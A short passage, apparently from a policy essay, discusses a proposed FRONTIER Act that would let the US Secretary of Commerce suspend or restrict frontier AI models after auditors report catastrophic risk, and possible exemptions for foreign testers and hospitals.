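Congress could make the promise binding. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders. According to Sexton, licensed private auditors would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Congress could add exemptions for foreign testers and hospitals to the same bill, as it exempted information from sanctions in 1988. BIS could not suspend those exemptions by letter, but if a sham institute found a gap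 in them, officials might have to wait for Congress to close it.
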